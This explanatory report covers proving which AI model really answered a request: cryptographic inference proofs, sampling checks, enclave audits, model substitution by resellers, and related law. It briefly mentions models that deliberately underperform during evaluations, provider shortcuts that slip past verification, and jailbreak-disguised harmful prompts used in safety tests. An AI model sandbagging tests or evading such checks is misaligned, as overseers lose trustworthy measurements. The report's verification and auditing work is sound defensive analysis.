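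The provider can choose the random points itself by hashing everything it has committed to so far. Anyone can then check the proof later, but a dishonest provider can also retry with altered data, so its chance of success per attempt has to be tiny. Solberg puts it at 2^−103 for Sable, under standard assumptions about the hash function. Even after 2^60 attempts, or about a billion billion, the provider's chance of success would be at most

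2^60 · 2^−103 = 2^−43

which is about one in nine trillion.

### Why most systems prove an integer version

These proofs rely on exact equations between whole numbers, but the results of ordinary inference depend slightly on the order in which the GPU adds numbers. Most systems therefore replace the model with an integer version whose output depends only on its inputs.

Sable's integer version stores each weight and each input to a matrix multiplication as an integer from −127 to 127. Each row of inputs and each column of weights has its own scale, which is always a power of two. The software adds up the products exactly and applies the scales once at the end, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result.

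The numbers must also stay within limits. Sable calculates modulo a prime p of about 2.13 billion, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. This is fast on a GPU, but an equation can hold for the remainders and be false for the original numbers. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 equals 2. A dishonest provider could use such an equation to pass off a wrong result, so Solberg proves that every relevant value is small enough to rule this out. The largest sum in an ordinary layer has 32,768 products of numbers up to 127, so it is at most 529 million.

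A valid proof therefore shows what the integer version would answer. The provider can serve that version if it tells its customers, but serving it while advertising the 16-bit model is itself an undisclosed substitution.

The alternative is to keep serving the floating-point model and accept that some answers it did produce will fail verification. In tests of Anthropic's system, FlashProve, the integer version's most likely token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of Wikipedia text, according to Solberg. If each token in a 100-token answer had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, fewer than one answer in a thousand would match throughout. The real share is probably higher, because a model's own answers are usually more predictable than Wikipedia text, but a provider that has to prove every token can't rely on a full match.

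Song points out that whether an honest provider fails to produce a proof depends on the model's hidden activations. An attacker who sends many requests and records which ones fail can therefore learn something about the model, even if every proof is zero-knowledge.

### From zkLLM to FlashProve

zkLLM, published in 2024, used sumcheck for matrix operations, table lookups for most other steps and a special protocol for attention. Solberg reports that it proved models with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes per inference. A 2025 preprint cited in noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* gives 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on one processor core, but does not describe the experimental setup.

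Proofs have since become much faster. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research workshop, reports that proofs have historically been many orders of magnitude slower than inference, but that recent work has made real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

Anthropic released FlashProve on November 2, 2026. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents it as a way for customers to detect a routing service that substitutes a cheaper model, or an attacker who tampers with the text. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built the system with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and published the code.

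They tested FlashProve on a public 4-bit version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. This mixture-of-experts model has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, names three design choices that make the system fast:

- The work depends on the 17 billion active parameters rather than all 400 billion.
- The provider proves requests in batches after answering them, so the model can process all the tokens of a finished text together.
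- The weights stream from the computer's main memory to the GPU, so one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory is enough. The computer needs about 290 gigabytes of main memory.

On one H100, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second in batches of 24 requests. A full batch takes almost four minutes, or about nine seconds of GPU time per request. A single request runs at 17 tokens per second, so 1,024 tokens take about a minute. The only previous system to have proved Maverick's output needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

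Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and the customer also downloads the 6.5-megabyte commitment. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on a processor with 24 threads and 21 seconds on a single thread, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference on eight H100s, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. The second figure is higher probably because a busy server uses its GPUs more efficiently.

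The provider computes the commitment once, in about 39 minutes, and can then use it for a limited number of requests because of the way FlashProve hides the weights. Solberg gives a maximum of 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. One GPU would take almost five years to reach that limit, but a thousand GPUs would reach it in less than two days. The provider would then need a new commitment. Because a hiding commitment does not reveal the weights, customers would also need evidence that the new one contains the same weights as the old one.

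### What a FlashProve proof covers

FlashProve can handle at most 1,024 tokens per request, or roughly 770 English words. The firm's whole contract would not fit.

By default, each proof checks only one token. It shows that the committed model ranks this token as the most likely to follow the preceding text in the window. The proof takes the earlier tokens as given, so it does not show that the committed model wrote them. A provider could write an answer with a cheap model and still pass if the checked token happened to match. If the cheap model picked the same token as the committed model 80% of the time, checking one random token would have only a 20% chance of exposing the substitution, and an auditor would need 14 such checks to raise that chance to 95%.

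An honest provider that serves the 16-bit model can also fail these checks. At the mismatch rates measured on Wikipedia text, it would fail about one in every 11 to 15 checks.

FlashProve also has an optional mode that checks every token of an answer, but the test is looser than requiring each token to be the most likely one. Neither mode checks whether the provider sampled tokens correctly, and a shortened answer passes as a complete one. The description "a proof that this model wrote this reply" therefore overstates what the default mode proves.

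Anthropic's model Claude helped build the system. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team wrote mathematical proofs of soundness, completeness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The system has two verification programs, a fast one in C++ and a slow reference version in Lean, which agreed on every test proof. The team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean description and the running code all describe the same protocol, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

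The program that produces the proofs has no such formal check. A bug in it should not make a correct verification program accept a false statement, but it could cause proofs of true statements to fail or reveal information about the weights.

Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress". It has demonstrated FlashProve on an open-weight model, but zero knowledge matters most for closed ones. As with an attested hash, customers of a closed model would still depend on the developer to tell them which model the commitment refers to. Hiding the weights can also make it unclear whether the provider did a large computation, since a nominally large model can take little compute to run.

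### Proving whole replies with Sable

Sable, which Solberg developed at MoonMath.ai, covers much longer texts and checks more of each answer. One proof covers every generated token, the rule for when the answer ends, and any random sampling. Because the proof covers the stopping rule, the provider can't cut an answer short and present it as complete. The random seed depends partly on a number the customer supplies, so the provider can't simply choose a convenient seed.

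Solberg tested three models on one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPU. For Qwen2.5-32B, a proof of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds and one of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds. The table compares these results with FlashProve's:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Tokens checked | One by default | Every generated token |
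| GPU time relative to inference | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Proof size | About 19 MB | 141 to 362 MB |
| Checking time | 17 seconds on 24 threads | 19 to 40 seconds on one core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Top tokens that differ from the 16-bit model | 6.8% and 9.4% | 13.7% |

The overhead figures are not directly comparable because Solberg measured Sable against his own software for serving the integer model. Against a faster 8-bit version in the serving program SGLang, Sable's overhead for 4,096 tokens was about 90 times, close to FlashProve's. The overhead against Solberg's software also varied by model. It was 17 to 21 times for the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B and up to 68 times for Qwen3-32B.

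The test requests consisted almost entirely of prompt tokens, with only 16 generated tokens. Proving time depends mainly on the total length, but a server takes longer to generate a token than to read one. The overhead should therefore be lower for requests with long answers.

**Loss of accuracy.** Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same top token as the 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions in Wikipedia text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. Solberg attributes about a third of this gap to storing some of the numbers used in attention at 8 bits. Choosing different tokens does not necessarily make a model's answers worse. For the two Qwen3 models, accuracy stayed within 1.6 percentage points of the 16-bit version on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test. FlashProve has no published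 results on such tests, so its effect on answer quality can't yet be compared with Sable's.

**The loss of secrecy.** Each Sable proof opens a small random part of the encoded weights. Solberg calculates that after T proofs, a customer would hold an expected share of

1 − e^(−153T / 2^22)

of the encoding. Half of it is enough to reconstruct every weight, and a customer would reach that point after about 19,000 proofs. A provider that used Sable for a closed model would therefore eventually give the model away. Proofs also reveal information about the text, so a provider shouldn't combine several customers' requests in one proof unless an auditor with the right to see all of them does the checking.

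Sable also requires customers to see the whole input. If the provider adds a hidden system prompt, the proof covers a different text from the one the customer has, and verification fails. This helps customers detect undisclosed instructions, but it makes Sable unsuitable for services that openly keep their system prompts secret.

The customer must get the commitment and the integer model's tables from a trusted public source rather than from the provider. With an open-weight model, anyone can recompute them from the published files. The provider can also refuse to answer. Some refusals are legitimate, because the integer model is undefined when an internal value becomes too large. A customer with the weights can repeat the calculation to check whether that happened.

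Solberg plans to make the proofs smaller by proving that the verification program would accept them, and to hide the weights in the same step. So far he has built only parts of this.

Attestable, a startup with $20 million in seed funding, makes a bolder claim. According to noze, the company writes that people considered practical zero-knowledge proofs impossible and that it has solved the problem. Its technical post says the system is limited to a window of 16,000 tokens and uses integers in matrix multiplication. The company calls both limits temporary, but by its own account it still has to overcome the mismatch between integer and ordinary serving. It describes its benchmarks as alpha results from a single H100.

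### Sampling the computation that really ran

Song's FlashProve-Next avoids the integer version. Despite its name, it is not an Anthropic project, since Song is an independent researcher. The provider serves its normal floating-point model and later proves that randomly chosen parts of the computation were correct:

1. The provider commits to its real weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule, and to the rounding error allowed in each operation.
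2. While the model runs, added software records the inputs and outputs of each block of computation.
3. After the answer is finished, the provider commits to these records. A hash then selects blocks and generated tokens at random, and more expensive blocks are more likely to be selected.
4. For each selected block, the provider proves that the recorded output follows from the recorded inputs, within the allowed rounding error.

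Each block starts from its own recorded inputs, so rounding errors don't accumulate from one block to the next and the allowed error can stay small. In Song's calibration on five models, no honest result fell outside the limits in about 3.8 million comparisons.

If a share σ of the computation, measured by cost, is bad, k random samples all miss it with probability

(1 − σ)^k

When half the compute is bad, an audit of k samples misses it with probability 2^−k, which is about one in a thousand for 10 samples and one in a million for 20.

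FlashProve-Next needs many more samples because the provider generates the hash itself and can keep trying. Song allows for 2^64 attempts and wants the provider's overall chance of cheating successfully to be at most 2^−40. That requires a chance of about 2^−104 per attempt, so about 104 samples. The default is 105 samples from each of three pools, or 315. If an outside party supplies the randomness, Song reduces the total to 153, with weaker security targets.

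By default, the guarantee applies only if at least half of the computation in a pool is faulty, or at least half of the generated tokens break the sampling rule. Song states that in every answer, a provider could skip just under half of the computation or replace just under half of the tokens and still meet the requirements. Random samples can expose smaller faults, but not reliably if the provider can retry. For example, 105 samples miss a 5% fault with probability 0.95^105, or about 0.46%, so a provider would evade detection after about 220 attempts on average.

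An auditor can choose stricter thresholds, at a higher cost:

| Bad share covered by the guarantee | Samples | Approximate proving cost relative to the default |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 315 | 1 |
| 30% or more | 615 | 1.95 |
| 20% or more | 981 | 3.1 |
| 10% or more | 2,073 | 6.6 |

Song chose 50% because common ways of cheating affect most of an answer's computation. If a provider sends a whole request to a cheaper model, every block is bad. In one measurement, quantizing all the matrix multiplications made 68% of the computation bad, or 100% when Song also counted the blocks that used the results. Sending only one request in ten to a substitute doesn't help the provider, because each answer has its own proof and the substitute's answers would fail theirs.

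The guarantee does not cover some shortcuts. A provider could set the internal values for the earlier text to zero partway through the model, then calculate the later layers correctly from those zeros. Song estimates that in an 80-layer model this could avoid about 70% of the work of reading the prompt, while only about 4% of the computation would count as bad. Nobody has measured how this would affect the answers. Song considers the shortcut too exotic to justify an expensive defense, but the saving is large enough to attract a provider that knows how the checks work.

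The demonstrations so far are small. A proof with 153 samples for the 0.6-billion-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B took 450 seconds of GPU time and produced an 8-megabyte file. Song has not yet completed the argument that this faster version is zero-knowledge. It is therefore still unproven whether sampling native computation will take less computation than FlashProve for a model the size of Maverick.

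### The cost of proving one reply in a hundred

A provider could prove only a random 1% of its replies. At 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary inference, this would add

1% · 70 = 70% to 1% · 95 = 95%

to the provider's total GPU time, nearly doubling it. To limit the extra to 10%, the provider could prove only about one reply in 700 to 950.

The actual overhead could be lower for long answers. Song notes that FlashProve's overhead is measured relative to reading a finished text, which is faster than writing it. If writing takes three to five times as long, as the DiFR experiments suggest, the overhead of proving 1% of replies would be about 14% to 32%.

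At $2.50 per GPU-hour, a 4,096-token Sable proof costs 6.4 cents. Proving 1% of a million requests like the ones Solberg tested would cost $640. Serving all million with his integer software would cost about $1,290 in GPU time, so the proofs would raise the total by about half.

A customer needs few proofs to detect frequent substitution. If a provider swaps 10% of its replies at random and each proof covers a whole reply, 29 proofs have a 95% chance of including at least one swapped reply. If 1% of replies are sampled for proof, collecting 29 proofs would take about 2,900 requests. With Sable and 4,096-token requests, the customer would download about 4 gigabytes for those 29 proofs and spend nine minutes checking them. Detecting a provider that swaps 1% of replies would take about 300 proofs, or 30,000 requests at the same sampling rate.

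As with re-execution, the customer should choose which replies to check only after receiving them, so the provider would have to keep the data needed for a proof until then. The customer should also count a missing proof as a failure unless the provider can justify it, since a provider that served another model would have an incentive to report an outage.

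## Linking the tested model to the deployed one

A test result applies to a product only if the product has the same served configuration that the tester used, or if someone has measured how much the differences matter.

Scores under one model name can vary widely. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 500 general-knowledge questions from MMLU. A 4-bit version answered 51.4% correctly, and a 16-bit version with a different context size answered 58.9%. They compare these with a published Llama score of 66.7%, obtained with five worked examples in the prompt. Three runs of the 4-bit version ranged from 48.6% to 52.6% because of random sampling. On a safety test, the 4-bit version gave toxic answers to 2.4% of prompts and the 16-bit version to 2.6%. This difference of one answer in 500 is too small to show whether quantization affected safety.

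Matching weights do not always show that the deployed system is the one that was tested. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had the same weights, but Fable also had classifiers that checked each request. A hash of the weights would be identical for both, but a safety test of one would not apply to the other.

### The leaderboard version of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick but entered a different version on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers. That version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, ranked second behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Many users assumed the score was for the public release, then noticed that the release lacked the leaderboard version's expressive, emoji-filled style.

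Meta had labeled the version "Experimental". According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, LMArena did not specifically forbid customized models, but readers had no notice that the results did not apply to the free download. Meta replied that it experiments with many variants and that this one was optimized for chat. Neowin reported that a Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated Llama 4 to raise its benchmark scores.

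In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on April 8, LMArena responded that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customization clearer. LMArena released more than 2,000 comparisons for public review, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and said it was updating its policies to support "fair, reproducible evaluations". The comparisons showed that the experimental version wrote longer, more formatted answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). AI News reported that the downloadable version then ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

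Readers took a score for one set of weights as a score for another. This was not model substitution in the usual sense, because LMArena's visitors got the model named on the label. A hash of the tested weights, published next to the score, would have let anyone who downloaded the release detect the difference. To be sure the hash matched the model it tested, LMArena would have needed to run the model itself or check an attestation from whoever did.

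### Safety studies that use unverified resellers

A reseller can substitute another model without the researcher's knowledge, so a score may be attributed to the wrong model. The 187 papers whose code points to shadow APIs attribute their results to named models, but readers can't tell from the papers which models produced those results. The most widely used service accounts for more than 5,900 citations, so later studies may have built on its outputs.

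The error can go in either direction. Zhang and colleagues sent the services 50 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection, disguised with known jailbreaks. When the jailbreak reversed each request's characters, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.95 for harmfulness through Google's API and about 0.82 through the three services. With another disguise, GPT-5-mini scored 0.01 through OpenAI's API and 0.05 through service A. A researcher using service A could report that attack as five times as effective as it is, although both scores are close to zero.

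A lower score does not necessarily mean stronger safeguards. A model has to decode a reversed request before it can comply, so a weaker substitute, or the right model with its reasoning switched off, may look safer because it can't understand the request.

Researchers also can't correct their results afterward. If a service sends a share ρ of requests to a substitute, the average harmfulness score is

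h_observed = (1 − ρ) · h_claimed + ρ · h_substitute

For Gemini 2.5 Flash on the reversed AdvBench requests, a service would produce the measured 0.82 whether it sent a fifth of its requests to a substitute scoring 0.30 or all of them to a substitute scoring 0.82.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers disclose which endpoint they used and verify it where feasible. A check is valid only for the period when it was done, because a reseller can change its supplier the following week.

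### Auditing and serving the same weights

Schnabl and colleagues designed a protocol for parties that do not trust one another. The developer wants to keep its weights secret. The auditor wants to keep the test questions from the developer, who could train the model on them. Customers want to know that the audited model is the one answering them. The protocol uses enclaves, which are trusted execution environments running software that anyone can inspect:

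1. **Agreement.** The auditor and a regulator agree on the audit code and the test data.
2. **Loading.** An enclave creates an encryption key and attests to the software it is running. The developer encrypts the weights for that enclave, and the auditor encrypts the code and data, so neither sees the other's material.
3. **Audit.** The enclave hashes the weights, code and data, runs the test and releases a single overall result, R. It publishes a signed attestation that ties R to the three hashes in a public log.
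4. **Service.** A second enclave retrieves that attestation and loads the developer's weights. If their hash differs from the audited one, it stops.
5. **Answer.** The customer sends an encrypted prompt, p, and receives an answer, x, with a signature that covers

hash(M) ‖ p ‖ x ‖ R

where M is the model and ‖ means that the values are joined together.

Taking the hash from the audit solves part of the reference problem for closed models. Customers normally depend on the developer to tell them which hash belongs to the advertised model. With the audit's hash, a customer can confirm that the model answering is the one that was audited, even without knowing anything else about it. If a model with a good audit score gives a harmful answer, the customer can also use the signed answer to show a regulator that the audit missed something.

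If the model is too large for the audit enclave, the developer can have an enclave quantize it and sign the hashes of both versions. The auditor then tests the smaller version while the developer serves the full one. This option weakens the link, because the signature proves only that the smaller version came from the full one, not that the two behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues consider the smaller version a valid approximation, but their own MMLU scores for the 4-bit and 16-bit versions differ by 7.5 percentage points.

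### What the prototype cost

The prototype ran the 4-bit Llama model in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves on ordinary processors, without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues tested general knowledge, summarization and toxic answers with 500 prompts each, and compared four setups:

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
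| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| One L40S GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave's reported cost is 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that ratio matches the four-core setup without an enclave. By the figures in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. At the enclave's speed, 50,000 tokens of test answers would take seven and a half hours, compared with about four minutes on the GPU.

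Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with confidential computing to reduce the overhead to about fivefold. Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured much smaller losses on such GPUs, often only a few percent with patched software. Overhead is therefore no longer a strong objection for a model that fits on one server.

The audit also requires every party to trust the hardware vendor. Repeating it on several vendors' hardware would let each party choose which attestation to believe, but a flaw in any one vendor's hardware could leak the weights or the test questions. A model can also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform during evaluations. Matching hashes can't detect this because the tested and deployed weights are the same.

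### Reusable certificates for secret weights

Imamura's October 2026 design for certifying secret source code can also work for secret weights. A public auditing program runs in a protected machine with a GPU and measures, for example, how well the model resists prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model reads). The hardware signs a certificate containing the score and a hash of the weights. Each server that later runs the model reports the hash of the weights it loaded, and customers compare it with the one in the certificate. Imamura has not yet built this version.

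The developer runs the audit once and can use the certificate for any number of servers. If the chip maker finds a security flaw and revokes the version of the hardware's software that issued the certificate, the certificate no longer passes verification. The developer then has to repeat the benchmark on an updated machine.

Imamura's design makes the audit settings public so that customers can judge what a score means. Schnabl and colleagues instead encrypt the auditor's code and questions. A safety benchmark probably needs public scoring rules and secret questions.

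If a developer published only its favorable audits, the scores could be misleading. Suppose a model gives toxic answers to 2.5% of prompts and each audit draws 500 prompts at random from a large pool. A typical audit would find 12 or 13 toxic answers, but the best of 20 would usually find only six or seven. Requiring developers to log every audit publicly, including any they abandon, would make such selective publication much harder.

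### Duties under the EU AI Act

Schnabl and colleagues cite the EU AI Act among the laws that mandate audits. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation, including evaluation results, up to date. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk must also evaluate them and test them adversarially. Under the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025, developers of these models report on safety and security to the EU's AI Office before release and keep the report current.

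The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate models itself and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. An official who tests only through an API has the same problem as a customer, because the developer could recognize the account and serve it a different configuration. With access to the servers, the official could compare the weights directly.

These duties produce documents and test results. None of them amounts to technical proof of which weights a server has loaded.

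### The US bills of late 2026

Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would give outside evaluators a larger role. None is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Who would evaluate models | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards and the power to block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Government approval before release |
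| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors released a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Under the draft, evaluators would test models before internal as well as public deployment. A model used only inside a company has no public endpoint for outsiders to check, but an on-site evaluator could compare hashes of the tested weights and the files on the production servers without the company publishing either.

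That comparison would be valid only until the next update. DeepSeek changed the weights behind one model name at least ten times in two years. Embedded evaluators would have to return after each change, and a licensing agency would have to decide which changes require a new approval. The FRONTIER Act's *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, July 2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later substantial modifications. This definition determines which models the bill covers, but not when an evaluator must repeat a test. The bill's sponsor has since revised it.

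The requirements that Hashim and colleagues list for the three bills do not include technical proof of the deployed model's identity. They report that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. A White House body called the SI Force has set a much closer deadline, telling frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Those auditors will also need a way to connect their results to the model the public uses.

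The SAFE AI Act would impose civil penalties for violations and let states adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). A state could then require proof of the model's identity. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the states' most demanding AI bills have so far made little progress, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law.

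### Remedies for customers

Customers can challenge a false model name under existing law. The US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, which the commission has long defined as claims or omissions likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. The deception need not be intentional. A model's name affects those decisions because buyers choose and pay by name. EU law also bans misleading statements about a product's main characteristics, but its rules on unfair commercial practices protect consumers rather than businesses. A European law firm would therefore depend mainly on its contract with the provider.

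Selling a small open-weight model as GPT-5 would be a clear case of misrepresentation. Undisclosed use of 8-bit weights is harder to judge, because a court would first have to decide whether the model's name implied a particular precision. A contract that states the version, the precision and the rules for fallback models avoids that dispute.

Substitution is also hard to prove, because a failed statistical test or a mismatched fingerprint is only indirect evidence of what the provider served. A signed receipt for each answer, combined with an attestation of the loaded weights, would be much stronger evidence.

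A customer also has to find the seller. Only one of the 17 shadow API services that Zhang and colleagues identified had a valid corporate registration, and such services typically take payment through individuals' accounts. These sellers are already breaking a contract, because the developers' terms prohibit reselling API keys.

### Agreements to pace AI development

The SAFE AI Act would also allow limits on the speed of AI progress. According to Hashim and colleagues, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to AI development. Laboratories or states could agree on similar limits, and each party would want evidence that the others were complying.

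Verified inference could provide three kinds of evidence about declared computers:

- **Which model is running.** An attestation or a cryptographic proof could show that a server uses the weights that evaluators tested, without revealing them to a competitor.
- **Whether it has changed.** As long as the hash stays the same, nobody has retrained that copy of the model.
- **How much work it accounts for.** Inspectors could re-run a random sample of logged requests to check that the reported work was real, then estimate how much of the data center's capacity it used.

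The unexplained capacity can matter a great deal. Suppose a data center has 100,000 GPUs that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, and verified requests account for 70% of its capacity. The remaining 30% could perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the July summary of the FRONTIER Act, in

10^26 / (30,000 · 4 × 10^14) ≈ 8.3 million seconds

or about 96 days.

Verified inference can prove that a particular computation took place, but it provides no evidence about what undeclared computers are running. A hidden cluster of 10,000 such GPUs could reach the same threshold in about 290 days while every proof from the declared data center remained valid. To search for hidden clusters, inspectors would need evidence from other sources, such as chip sales, electricity use and site visits.

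Even on declared computers, inference can contribute to training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and developers train it using their scores. A served model's weights could stay the same while developers used its answers to train another model in a different building. A hash also doesn't show whether a model is helping customers or doing AI research. Inspectors could read the prompts to find out, but that would expose confidential work. The "meaningful human oversight" that the SAFE AI Act would let the government require also depends on how people use a model, not on which weights it has.

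Hardware attestation is also less trustworthy between rival states. Imamura cites an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts attestation keys from a server's memory connection with equipment costing less than $1,000. An attacker with those keys can forge reports. A neutral host would reduce this risk, but a state that runs its own data centers has physical access and a motive to cheat. Rivals could require attestations from two independent chip makers, so that a forger would have to break both, but this would increase the risk of leaking the weights. Cryptographic proofs would not depend on either chip maker, but even FlashProve, which is far faster than earlier systems, takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference. Inspectors could therefore use them only for random checks of declared servers.
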